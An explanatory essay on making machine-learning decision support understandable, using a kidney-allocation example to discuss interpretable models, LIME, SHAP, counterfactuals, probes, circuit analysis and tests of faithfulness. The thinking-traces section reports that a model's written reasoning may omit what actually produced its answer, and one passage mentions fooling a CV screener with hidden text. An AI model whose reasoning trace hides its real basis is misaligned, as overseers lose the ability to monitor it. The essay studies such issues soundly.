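# Explainability and human moral norms in machine learning decision support

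## What is opaque about machine decision support, and why does it matter for moral decisions?

Decision support is software that recommends, scores or ranks while a person makes the decision. In several US states, judges see a computed estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending before they rule on bail, sentencing or parole. Schools use early warning systems to flag pupils who look likely to fail, and transplant services score both patients and organs. More and more of this software uses machine learning, methods by which a computer derives a rule from examples. Such rules can be accurate but very hard to follow, sometimes even for the people who built the system. A model is opaque to anyone who cannot find out or understand how it turns inputs into outputs.

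Few people mind not knowing why a system recommended a film, but they have more reason to mind when a choice depends on moral considerations such as need, fairness or consent. Moral decision support is machine help with such choices, including direct moral advice.

The running example is a hospital that trains a model on records of past transplants. For each donated kidney, the model ranks the waiting patients, and a transplant doctor decides who gets the offer. The patients are the decision subjects, meaning the people the decision is about. The example is imaginary, since the United States ranks kidney patients by a published table of points, but it is plausible. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) lists a donor organ going to another patient among the typical outputs of decision systems, along with a refused credit card and a denied bail request. Two other uses also come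 up: models that predict what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, so that doctors and relatives can respect those wishes, and chatbots that people ask for moral advice, such as whether to report a colleague or move a parent into a care home.

### Programmed rules and learned models

The American points table is a good example of a programmed rule. Under the policy that took effect on 31 October 2024, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network gives a candidate 1/365 of a point for each day of waiting and 4 points for having been a living donor (OPTN, 2024). A past donation therefore adds as much to the total as four years of waiting. The patients who are hardest to match get 202.10 points, more than anyone could get by waiting. People chose each of these numbers, and anyone who disagrees with one can point to it. A new scheme called Continuous Distribution may eventually replace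 the table, but HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency told the network to pause its development.

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, calls hand-written programs transparent by design because a person thought up every step. In machine learning, people supply the data and the computer derives the rule, which it can keep revising as more data arrive. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies machine learning to kidney allocation. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient, largely because the usual sequence of offers takes too long for organs that are hard to place. The researchers took the records of 100,674 kidneys, including the donor's age, laboratory values and biopsy results, and trained several models to predict whether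 any of the first 100 offers would be accepted. They then tested the models on 21,574 kidneys held back from training. The most accurate model used XGBoost, a method that adds together many small decision trees, and was right 81.5% of the time. It is meant to identify kidneys that should leave the normal order of offers, not to rank patients.

A learned rule need not be opaque. The network also scores adult candidates for expected survival after a transplant, and statisticians got the weights for that score by fitting a model to the survival times of past recipients. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) prints the whole formula. It has four ingredients: age, years on dialysis, diabetes, and any earlier organ transplant. For a candidate aged 52.88 with none of the other three, the sum is

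0.047 × (52.88 − 25) + 0.130 = 1.44,

where the 0.130 is a fixed amount for patients not yet on dialysis. That converts to a score of 18%, and scores of 20% or lower bring priority for the kidneys that should last longest. If the same candidate had diabetes, the sum would come to about 1.94. Since a sum of 1.87 already converts to 32%, the priority would be gone. Anyone with a calculator can find this out.

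The network's kidney committee had asked for a score with four factors for the sake of "simplicity and transparency", and this seems to have reduced predictive power only slightly. On a common measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect prediction, the four-factor score reaches 0.69, and a model with every available factor reaches about 0.72. Simplifying a model may reduce predictive power more in other tasks.

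Under full automation the output takes effect without anyone deciding, but in decision support it is one piece of evidence, and a person has to know how much weight to give it. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) describes an invented early warning system that is 93% accurate overall. Only 30 of the 80 pupils it flags go on to fail, so a teacher who took the flag as a verdict would be wrong more often than right.

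In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making it is blurry. Walmsley cites experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. A tool that officially supports a decision may therefore end up making it. Pollack and colleagues propose deliberately combining the two roles. Readable rules would decide on 93.5% of the test kidneys, provided the rules pass an audit, and a human expert or a more complex model would decide on the rest.

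### Three sources of opacity

When a machine learning model helps decide who receives a kidney, a patient who is passed over may be unable to find out why. The model's owner may keep it secret, the patient may lack the training to understand it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. These obstacles are easy to confuse, but each needs a different remedy.

The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. COMPAS, the best-known program for scoring the risk of reoffending in American courts, belongs to a company that treats its calculations as trade secrets. They might be quite simple, but nobody outside the company can tell. Walmsley notes that some defendants have also had no chance to cross-examine the system as they could a human witness. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, but it need not always be to everyone, since people who know a rule can game it. For example, a job applicant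 who learned that a screening program favours certain universities could type those universities' names into a CV in invisible white text. In such cases, it may be better to disclose the rule only to an inspector bound to confidentiality.

A public rule can still be opaque to people without expertise. An adult's waiting time for a kidney starts when a standard measure of kidney function falls to 20 or when dialysis begins, whichever comes first. Laboratories long estimated that function with equations that included the patient's race. Specialists could read these equations, but a patient would first have had to know that they existed. For some Black patients, the result stayed above 20 when an equation without race would have put them at 20 or below, so their waiting time began too late.

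Plain explanations and practical assistance helped. In a sample letter, the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023) tells Black patients that they may be eligible for an adjustment, describes the laboratory report that would prove it, and promises that staff will search their medical records. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) gave transplant programmes until 3 January 2024 to finish the corrections. According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the policy led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates, though rates have since begun to fall again.

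Complexity can make a system opaque even to experts. Müller writes that when a system involves machine learning, the specialist will typically not know how it found a pattern, or what the pattern is. If a kidney specialist had the full XGBoost model and had taken a course in statistics, secrecy and ignorance would no longer be obstacles, but the model would still consist of many small trees whose joint effect nobody can trace by eye. The remedies for complexity are technical. Developers can build a model simple enough to read, or use a separate method to explain the output afterwards.

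A remedy for opacity does little good if it addresses the wrong cause. A court order for the source code does little for a defendant if the code is too tangled to understand, and a simple model doesn't help a patient if its owner refuses to publish it. One system can be opaque in all three ways at once.

### Transparent to whom, and for what

Whether a model is transparent depends on the person and their purpose. It is transparent to someone when the knowledge they need about it is available to them. Walmsley distinguishes between asking how a system weighs its inputs in general and asking how it arrived at one particular output. A prisoner with a COMPAS score of 80% may want to know how the program treats its 137 questions, or only why the score was 80%.

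The developer of the kidney ranker needs to know how it works in general, in enough detail to find faults. The doctor has a specific patient and little time, and needs to know how far to trust this recommendation. For the survival score, this means knowing that it separates patients at opposite ends of the scale fairly well but cannot reliably predict which of two similar patients will live longer.

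The patient's needs are different, and often simpler. In the American system, a candidate whose record lacks one of the four survival factors counts as outside the top 20%, and a candidate without a verified dialysis start date gets no points for dialysis before registration. A patient who knows these two facts can call the hospital to have the record corrected, without knowing the survival statistics behind the score.

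An auditor looks for patterns across many cases, and may not need to see inside the model. Journalists who examined COMPAS in 2016 had no access to its formula. They compared its scores with what people later did, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Walmsley points out that bias against a group shows up in statistics like these, whereas someone can nearly always find a plausible defence for a single unfair decision. An explanation that satisfies a patient could therefore be no help to an auditor looking for bias.

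### Reasons that move and reasons that count

A landlord repairs a tenant's boiler because an inspector is coming. The tenant has a baby and the flat is cold, so the repair is the right thing to do, but the landlord does it for a poor reason. The inspection is the landlord's motivating reason, the consideration that led to the act. The baby's need for heat is a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of the repair whether or not the landlord thought of it.

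A model has no motives in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalent is whatever in the input and the computation actually produced the output, and, like a motive, this can differ from a good reason. Pollack and colleagues describe a learned rule that depends on whether the donor was shorter than 65 centimetres. Height itself is probably irrelevant, but a donor that short is a very small child. The height rule may predict just as well as a rule about donors under two years old, but the age rule would stand up better to a doctor's questions because it identifies the relevant fact.

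Someone who asks "why did this patient come fourth?" may want to know what produced the ranking, or may want a justification showing that good normative reasons support it. A doctor might defend the ranking by saying that the patients ranked higher had waited longer, when the model had relied on postcodes. The defence could be sound even though it gives a false account of how the model produced the ranking.

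When people know which factors drive a score, they can also argue about whether those factors should count. The public formula for the American index of donor kidney quality used to include the donor's race, which could worsen a kidney's score by up to 20%. According to the American Kidney Fund, a committee of the transplant network objected that race is a social construct and a poor proxy for genetic variation, and the network removed race from the formula.

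### Why moral decisions raise the stakes

People expect reasons for moral decisions, whereas they can judge a weather forecast by whether it turns out to be right. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Lima and colleagues that people want machines to justify moral judgements to the same extent as humans. Keswani and colleagues also interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Of these, 13 thought that AI might be useful and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

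One objection is that humans are opaque too. Müller reports the argument of Zerilli and colleagues that it may be a double standard to demand explanations from machines when people often cannot give them. The objection works against demands for a complete trace of the computation, since no doctor can supply one for a human brain. It is weaker against a request for the considerations that counted for and against each patient, since patients already ask doctors for these. A further dispute is whether a good justification could be enough when nobody can explain the model.

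A second difficulty is that there is often no known right answer to check against. The XGBoost model's 81.5% accuracy measures agreement with what happened to past kidneys, which reflects what people decided and may not be what they should have decided. When Pollack and colleagues had a language model compare 113 of their readable rules with the medical literature, it proposed reversing eight. Six of those concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may last as well as others, according to recent studies. If so, those six rules reproduced a mistake in past decisions.

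A system that recommends when to offer a kidney out of sequence depends on both a prediction and a value judgement. Let *p* be the chance that someone accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping it in the normal order risks losing it, with an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Sending it out of sequence risks needlessly passing over people higher on the list, with an expected loss of β*p*, where β expresses how bad a needless bypass is compared with risking the kidney. The two losses are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + β). The study sets β at 0.5, which treats risking a kidney as twice as bad as a needless bypass, so leaving the sequence has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is below two thirds. With β at 2, the threshold would be one third. Transplant records can improve the estimate of *p*, but the choice of β depends on someone's view of fairness.

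Participants in a study by Keswani and colleagues gave different weights to the same facts about patients. Ten of the 20 treated some feature as mattering only past a threshold, or in some other way that was not proportional. Four changed their minds during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. Twenty volunteers cannot show how common each view is in the population, but their disagreement makes it doubtful that one ranking could represent everyone's views. When people disagree about the weights, a patient who loses out under them has a stronger claim to know what they were.

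The remaining questions are whether anyone can make models understandable, whether the explanations are true, whether a model can weigh considerations as human moral norms require, and when it is acceptable to rely on a model that nobody can explain. They also include how explanations affect the judgement of the people who receive them, what a decision subject is owed, and who must answer for the result.

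## How can a learned model be made understandable?

Researchers call a model interpretable if a person can follow its computation from input to output. For a more complex model, they can add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. The choice depends partly on what people want to know. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists several questions, including how a system works, why it gave a certain output, why it did not give another, and how to get a different one. Someone who can read the whole model can work out the answers to all of these, whereas most post hoc methods supply only one.

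### Models that people can read

Kieser and colleagues describe a demanding standard for readability, under which a user can follow each step the model takes. For instance, a teacher could trace how much a pupil's physics knowledge and problem-solving skill each contribute to a prediction of failure. The four-factor survival score for kidney candidates meets this standard.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for using interpretable models in such decisions. One of her examples predicts whether the police will arrest someone again within two years. Its only rules are to predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and to predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate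 as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

The rules look like something a person might have made up, but a computer found them. The algorithm, CORELS, searches for the rule list *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS relies on theorems that exclude most of them in bulk. On the Florida data it finished in under a minute.

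Another algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces point scores like the ones doctors have long drawn up by hand. Its score for arrest within three years of release from prison has five items. Two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or over subtracts one. The other two items also concern prior arrests. Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, has 2 points, or a risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 45 with the same record has 0 points, or a risk of 26.9%.

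A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of branching questions, and people can follow it if it is small. Explainable boosting machines allow more detail. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes their predictions as a sum of separate contributions from the inputs. A model of this kind that ranks patients for kidney transplants could show one curve for age and another for years on dialysis. A doctor could check any of the curves, though thirty curves are harder to keep in mind than three rules.

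A decision made by a long model can still have a short explanation. Rudin describes a lender that refuses a loan if any condition on a list holds, such as a short credit history together with a past default. The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but a rejected applicant needs to see only the one that applied.

Simple models are also easier to use properly. If 1% of entries on a form are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, so judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. The omission would be easy to notice in a list of three rules.

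A readable model can also expose faults in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records of cables that went back to the 1890s. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from seeing what a model had learned, correcting the data and trying again.

### What simplicity costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, mainly for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that many different models may fit a limited set of records about equally well. The larger this group, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Her argument makes a simple and accurate model likely in many cases but does not guarantee one. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that some tasks may have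 no such model.

Some results fit Rudin's view closely. In a 2018 contest on credit data, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, lost nothing in performance and won a prize. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine with nine alternatives at detecting heart disease from survey answers. The explainable model scored 0.8430, while TabICL, a large neural network, scored 0.8440. None of the nine beat the explainable model by as much as 0.005, the margin the researchers had set in advance. It assessed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes.

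Comparisons across many tasks are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) introduced an ongoing comparison of methods for tabular data, which now covers 51 datasets. It ranks the methods using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a standard random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, has a rating of 1,000, and a method rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it about 91% of the time.

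In the November 2026 results in *TabAbax* (2026), a carefully tuned explainable boosting machine has a rating of 1,220. Tuned XGBoost, the method that did best in the kidney study by Pollack and colleagues, has 1,336, and the top method has 1,957. XGBoost would therefore beat the explainable boosting machine about two times in three, and the top method would beat it almost every time. A tuned linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, has a rating of 949. But a win can be narrow. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error about 21% lower than the explainable boosting machine's and about 18% lower than XGBoost's.

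The best complex models have pulled ahead since Rudin wrote. LightGBM, another method that adds up decision trees, was 37 points behind the leader when TabArena launched in 2025 and is 547 points behind in the 2026 results. Most of the new leaders are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train on many tables and then apply to a new one. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), these models and automated systems that combine several models fill the top ten.

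Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.701 on one dataset where XGBoost scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so the large gap there came mainly from the straight-line form of the weighted sum.

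It is hard to know in advance which interpretable model will work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines were best at predicting quantities, followed closely by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. They were also best at sorting cases into two classes, but the ranking of most other methods changed from one dataset to the next. None of the measured properties of the data reliably predicted which method would do best. One algorithm, which searches for the smallest accurate decision tree, took about a hundred times as long to run as the usual method of growing a tree.

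A hospital would therefore have to build several readable models on its own records and compare them with the best complex one, rather than rely on a league table. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. It cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the last few per cent matter depends on the decision. In kidney allocation, a small loss of accuracy could waste some organs.

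A simple form does not ensure that people understand a model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of real policy decisions in which interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability.

Simple models fail most clearly with images and text. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Babic and colleagues think the prospects for a simple model depend on whether a few quantities can stand in for the full data, and such quantities can be hard to find.

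For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in its training pictures, and it shows the resemblances it added up to reach that answer. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones her colleagues derived them from. They are only partly readable, because a person can see which parts the network matched but can't easily see how it computed the resemblance. No existing readable model is as capable as a chatbot that reads a family's account of a parent's illness and advises on a care home.

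### One patient, explained afterwards

Suppose the hospital keeps a complex model for ranking kidney patients. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only two features vary.

| Long wait | High expected benefit | Priority score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 |
| Yes | No | 50 |
| No | Yes | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 90 |

A long wait alone adds 10 points to the baseline, and high expected benefit alone adds 20. Together they add 50, so 20 of those points come from the combination. A doctor who can see only the final score wants to know why a patient with both features got 90.

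*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method for estimating which inputs mattered for a single output of a model. LIME is designed to work with any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. It creates many altered versions of one case by removing features at random, then runs the complex model on each version. It fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its weights serve as the explanation.

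In symbols, the explanation of a case *x* is the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]².

Here *f* is the complex model and *z* is an altered case. The simplified description *z*′ records only what a person could read, such as which words a text contains. The weight π(*z*) shrinks as *z* gets further from *x*, so L measures how much the two models disagree near *x*. Ω penalises complexity. In practice, LIME limits the number of features, for example to ten.

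The kidney example has only four possible cases. If LIME weights all four equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 35 and adds 20 for a long wait and 30 for high benefit. It misses every true score by 5 points, because adding separate effects cannot reproduce a bonus for the combination. If LIME gives almost no weight to the baseline patient, who differs most from the patient in question, the effects rise to about 30 and 40. Both results are correct for the neighbourhood they describe, and the person running LIME chooses the size of that neighbourhood.

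Babic and colleagues object that LIME's explanations change from person to person. If one model assesses Steve and Stacey for a loan, LIME may weight income and debt differently for each of them, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this limit and add that LIME may be unable to give an accurate explanation if the complex model behaves irregularly even close to the case.

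LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts they had kept out of its training. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time.

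In another test, they trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. Only 3 did after also seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. All the students had taken a course in machine learning, so doctors or patients might not notice such a fault as readily.

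### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Unlike LIME's weights, Shapley values always add up to the score, so they are suitable for showing how much of an output each input accounts for. They come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds or costs of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them into SHAP, a general method for explaining models, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

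The method adds the patient's features one at a time and records how much each raises the score. Each feature's gain depends on the order. If the long wait comes first, it raises the score from 40 to 50, a gain of 10. If it comes after high benefit, it raises the score from 60 to 90, a gain of 30. The wait's share is the average of these gains, 20. High benefit adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its share is 30. The two shares sum to 50, the full rise from 40 to 90. Averaging splits the 20-point bonus for the combination evenly between the two features.

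With more features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ].

F is the set of all features, and |F| is the number of features in it. The sum runs over every group S that leaves out *i*, and *v*(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. The last bracket is the change in score when *i* is added to S. The fraction before it is the proportion of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

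Lundberg and Lee show that this averaging method gives the only division of the output into separate shares that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

The shares still depend on the starting point. SHAP normally starts from the model's average prediction, not from a baseline patient. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average score is 60. The same patient's score of 90 is then 30 points above the average, with 12.5 points due to the wait and 17.5 to the benefit. A doctor cannot interpret the shares without knowing the starting point.

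Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because 20 features already form more than a million groups. Software instead estimates the shares, for example by running LIME with a special set of weights. Common shortcuts assume that features are independent, so the model may be used to score patients who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years on dialysis.

### What would have changed the outcome

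A patient may care less about how much each input contributed to a decision than about what would have changed it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose explaining a decision by giving the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered it. In their example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. The bank can do this without publishing its model or requiring the applicant to understand how it works.

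Suppose the hospital offers a kidney only to patients who score at least 70. The patient with 90 points qualifies, but would score only 60 without the long wait and 50 without the high expected benefit. The patient therefore needs both features to qualify, even though their Shapley shares differ.

It is not always obvious which change is smallest, because the model provides no common measure for comparing a few years of waiting with a difference in expected benefit. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which factors a person could actually change. Rudin doubts that this is enough. One loan applicant may find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender rarely knows which. Kidney patients can do even less to change their scores. A longer wait would raise a patient's score from 60 points to 90, but the patient can do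 nothing except wait.

These calculations don't show whether waiting time should count. The results would be the same if the first column of the table recorded whether the patient had given money to the hospital. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple organ-allocation system that weighs all the accepted factors properly but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone could understand that rule without having a good reason to accept it.

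### Looking inside a neural network

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals need only a model's inputs and outputs. With a neural network, researchers can also examine what happens in between. The network passes its input through many layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, do this for every word or part of a word. Researchers with access to a model can record all of this internal activity, but a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

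A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a network's internal activity. Suppose a network ranks kidney patients from their doctors' notes, and someone suspects that it picks up whether a patient lives alone. They gather notes on patients who do and patients who do not, and record the activity *h* in one layer for each note. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w*·*h* + *b* positive for one group and negative for the other. If the same *w* and *b* also separate new notes, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it.

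To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the network's activity and observe the output. They can strengthen the pattern that the probe found, remove it, or copy in activity from a different input. If patients who live alone move up the ranking when the pattern is removed, it was probably lowering their rank, although removing it may also have disturbed something else.

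In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in the activity of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one recognisable thing. When they forced the bridge pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. *XNNTab* uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network for tables of data readable, and the result scored within 0.01 of an ordinary neural network on all seven datasets tested.

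Circuit analysis is more ambitious, since it tries to trace how a model's internal patterns lead from the input to the output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that patterns for Texas became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with patterns for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model had used the intermediate step. But they found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model when it came out in 2024, and a question about a state capital is much simpler than one about a care home.

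Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took an approach closer to Rudin's in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models in which most connections were zero, so that people could follow complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. Keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of active connections was still an unsolved problem, and leading models are far larger.

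Babic and colleagues think the inner workings of large general-purpose models are extremely difficult to explain. A Canadian bill proposed requiring owners of AI systems to give the reasons or main factors behind a prediction, but Babic and colleagues doubt that this is possible for large language models. They seem to be right about fully explaining an answer to an open-ended question. Probes and interventions are more useful for narrow questions, such as whether one suspected factor affects a ranking.

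### Thinking traces

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In this text, called the thinking trace, a model may list options, work through a calculation or correct an earlier mistake. If someone asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague, it might use the trace to weigh loyalty to the colleague against the harm to customers. The trace is much easier to read than a circuit because it is in ordinary language, but some companies show users only a summary.

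Unlike an explanation that a model writes after its answer, a thinking trace can help to produce the answer, because each piece of text the model generates can depend on everything before it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to use the trace as working memory, because it can do only a limited amount of computation between one piece of text and the next. On easier tasks, the model may already have computed an answer before the trace begins, and the trace may then leave out whatever led to it.

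## Do explanations describe what the model did?

A thinking trace can leave out whatever led to the answer, and so can other explanations. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader. Readers can judge plausibility themselves, but they usually cannot see the facts about the model that determine faithfulness.

### Faithful or merely plausible

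Explanations of image classifiers are often saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier research about edge detectors, which trace the outlines of objects. An edge detector uses only the photograph and no information about the classifier. Its outline of a bird can look like a plausible explanation of how a classifier recognized the bird, but the outline would be the same for a classifier that relied entirely on the sky, so it is not faithful to what the classifier did.

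LIME's explanation of the program that told wolves from huskies sounded absurd but was accurate, because the program was using snow to recognise wolves. A developer who kept only the explanations that made sense would have thrown away this useful one.

Babic and colleagues regard the output of LIME and SHAP as rationalisation. They think an explanation should supply the equivalent of a motivating reason, and that these methods supply at most a normative one. This seems too strong for the wolf example, since snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf, and LIME identified it because it affected the output. Researchers can test whether a particular explanation is a rationalisation.

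### Tests against the model

One way to test an explanation is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a model's parameters hold everything it has learned, so an explanation that ignores them cannot help anyone find a fault in the model. For a model that computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, a simple explanation is the pair of weights, 3 and 1. Replacing the weights with random numbers changes that explanation too. The researchers applied this test to image networks, resetting all the weights or one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also compared the maps from a network trained on shuffled labels with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

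*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data, although both methods had scored well on other measures.

Earlier criticism of Guided Backpropagation may have been too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test result depends on the pictures used. In its experiments, each picture contained more than one object, and different models were trained to label different objects. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained models looked clearly different from its maps for a random model.

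Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* introduces an image network called HiT, whose maps changed a great deal when its designers randomised it. They concluded that the maps show what the model sees, but the test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the model.

In another test, Remove and Retrain, researchers delete the features that an explanation rates as most important, train the model again and measure how much worse it gets. If an explanation of the kidney ranker attributes most of the ranking to waiting time, a model retrained without waiting time should do noticeably worse. But the result can be hard to interpret. Years on dialysis rise with waiting time, so the new model might use them instead and lose little accuracy, even if the old model relied on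 waiting time. The test also requires the training data, which a patient or an outside auditor rarely has.

A quicker version keeps the model the same and changes only its input, for instance by setting the patient's waiting time to the average and running the model again. This tests the actual model, but the new input can describe a patient who could not exist.

The cleanest test of an explanation uses a model whose workings the researchers already know, so they can compare the explanation with what the model did. Hospitals can rarely run this test, because they want explanations for models whose workings nobody knows.

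### When methods disagree

A hospital without a right answer to check against could still run several explanation methods on the same patient. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

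The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest compares the *k* most important features according to each method:

feature agreement = (number of features on both lists) / *k*.

Suppose LIME's top three features for a kidney patient are waiting time, age and diabetes, while SHAP's are waiting time, blood group and age. Two features appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure, rank agreement, also requires a feature to have the same position on both lists. Only waiting time does, so rank agreement is 1/3.

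Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset contained seven features of each of 4,937 defendants, which a neural network used to predict whether COMPAS would rate them high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features ran in opposite directions for several defendants. The methods agreed somewhat more on which five features mattered most, but any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three, and random lists would share five sevenths of their entries on average.

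Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. On the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, agreement varied between pairs of methods. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked whole regions of a picture in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

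Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure slightly different things. For the patient with 90 points, LIME and SHAP attributed anywhere from 12.5 to about 30 points to a long wait, depending on the settings and the starting point, and all of these numbers were correct for what they measured.

Users often don't know which question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another group of 25 researchers and data scientists. In 86% of the responses, people either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Because there is so little to guide the choice of method and settings, whoever supplies an explanation can use that choice to shape it.

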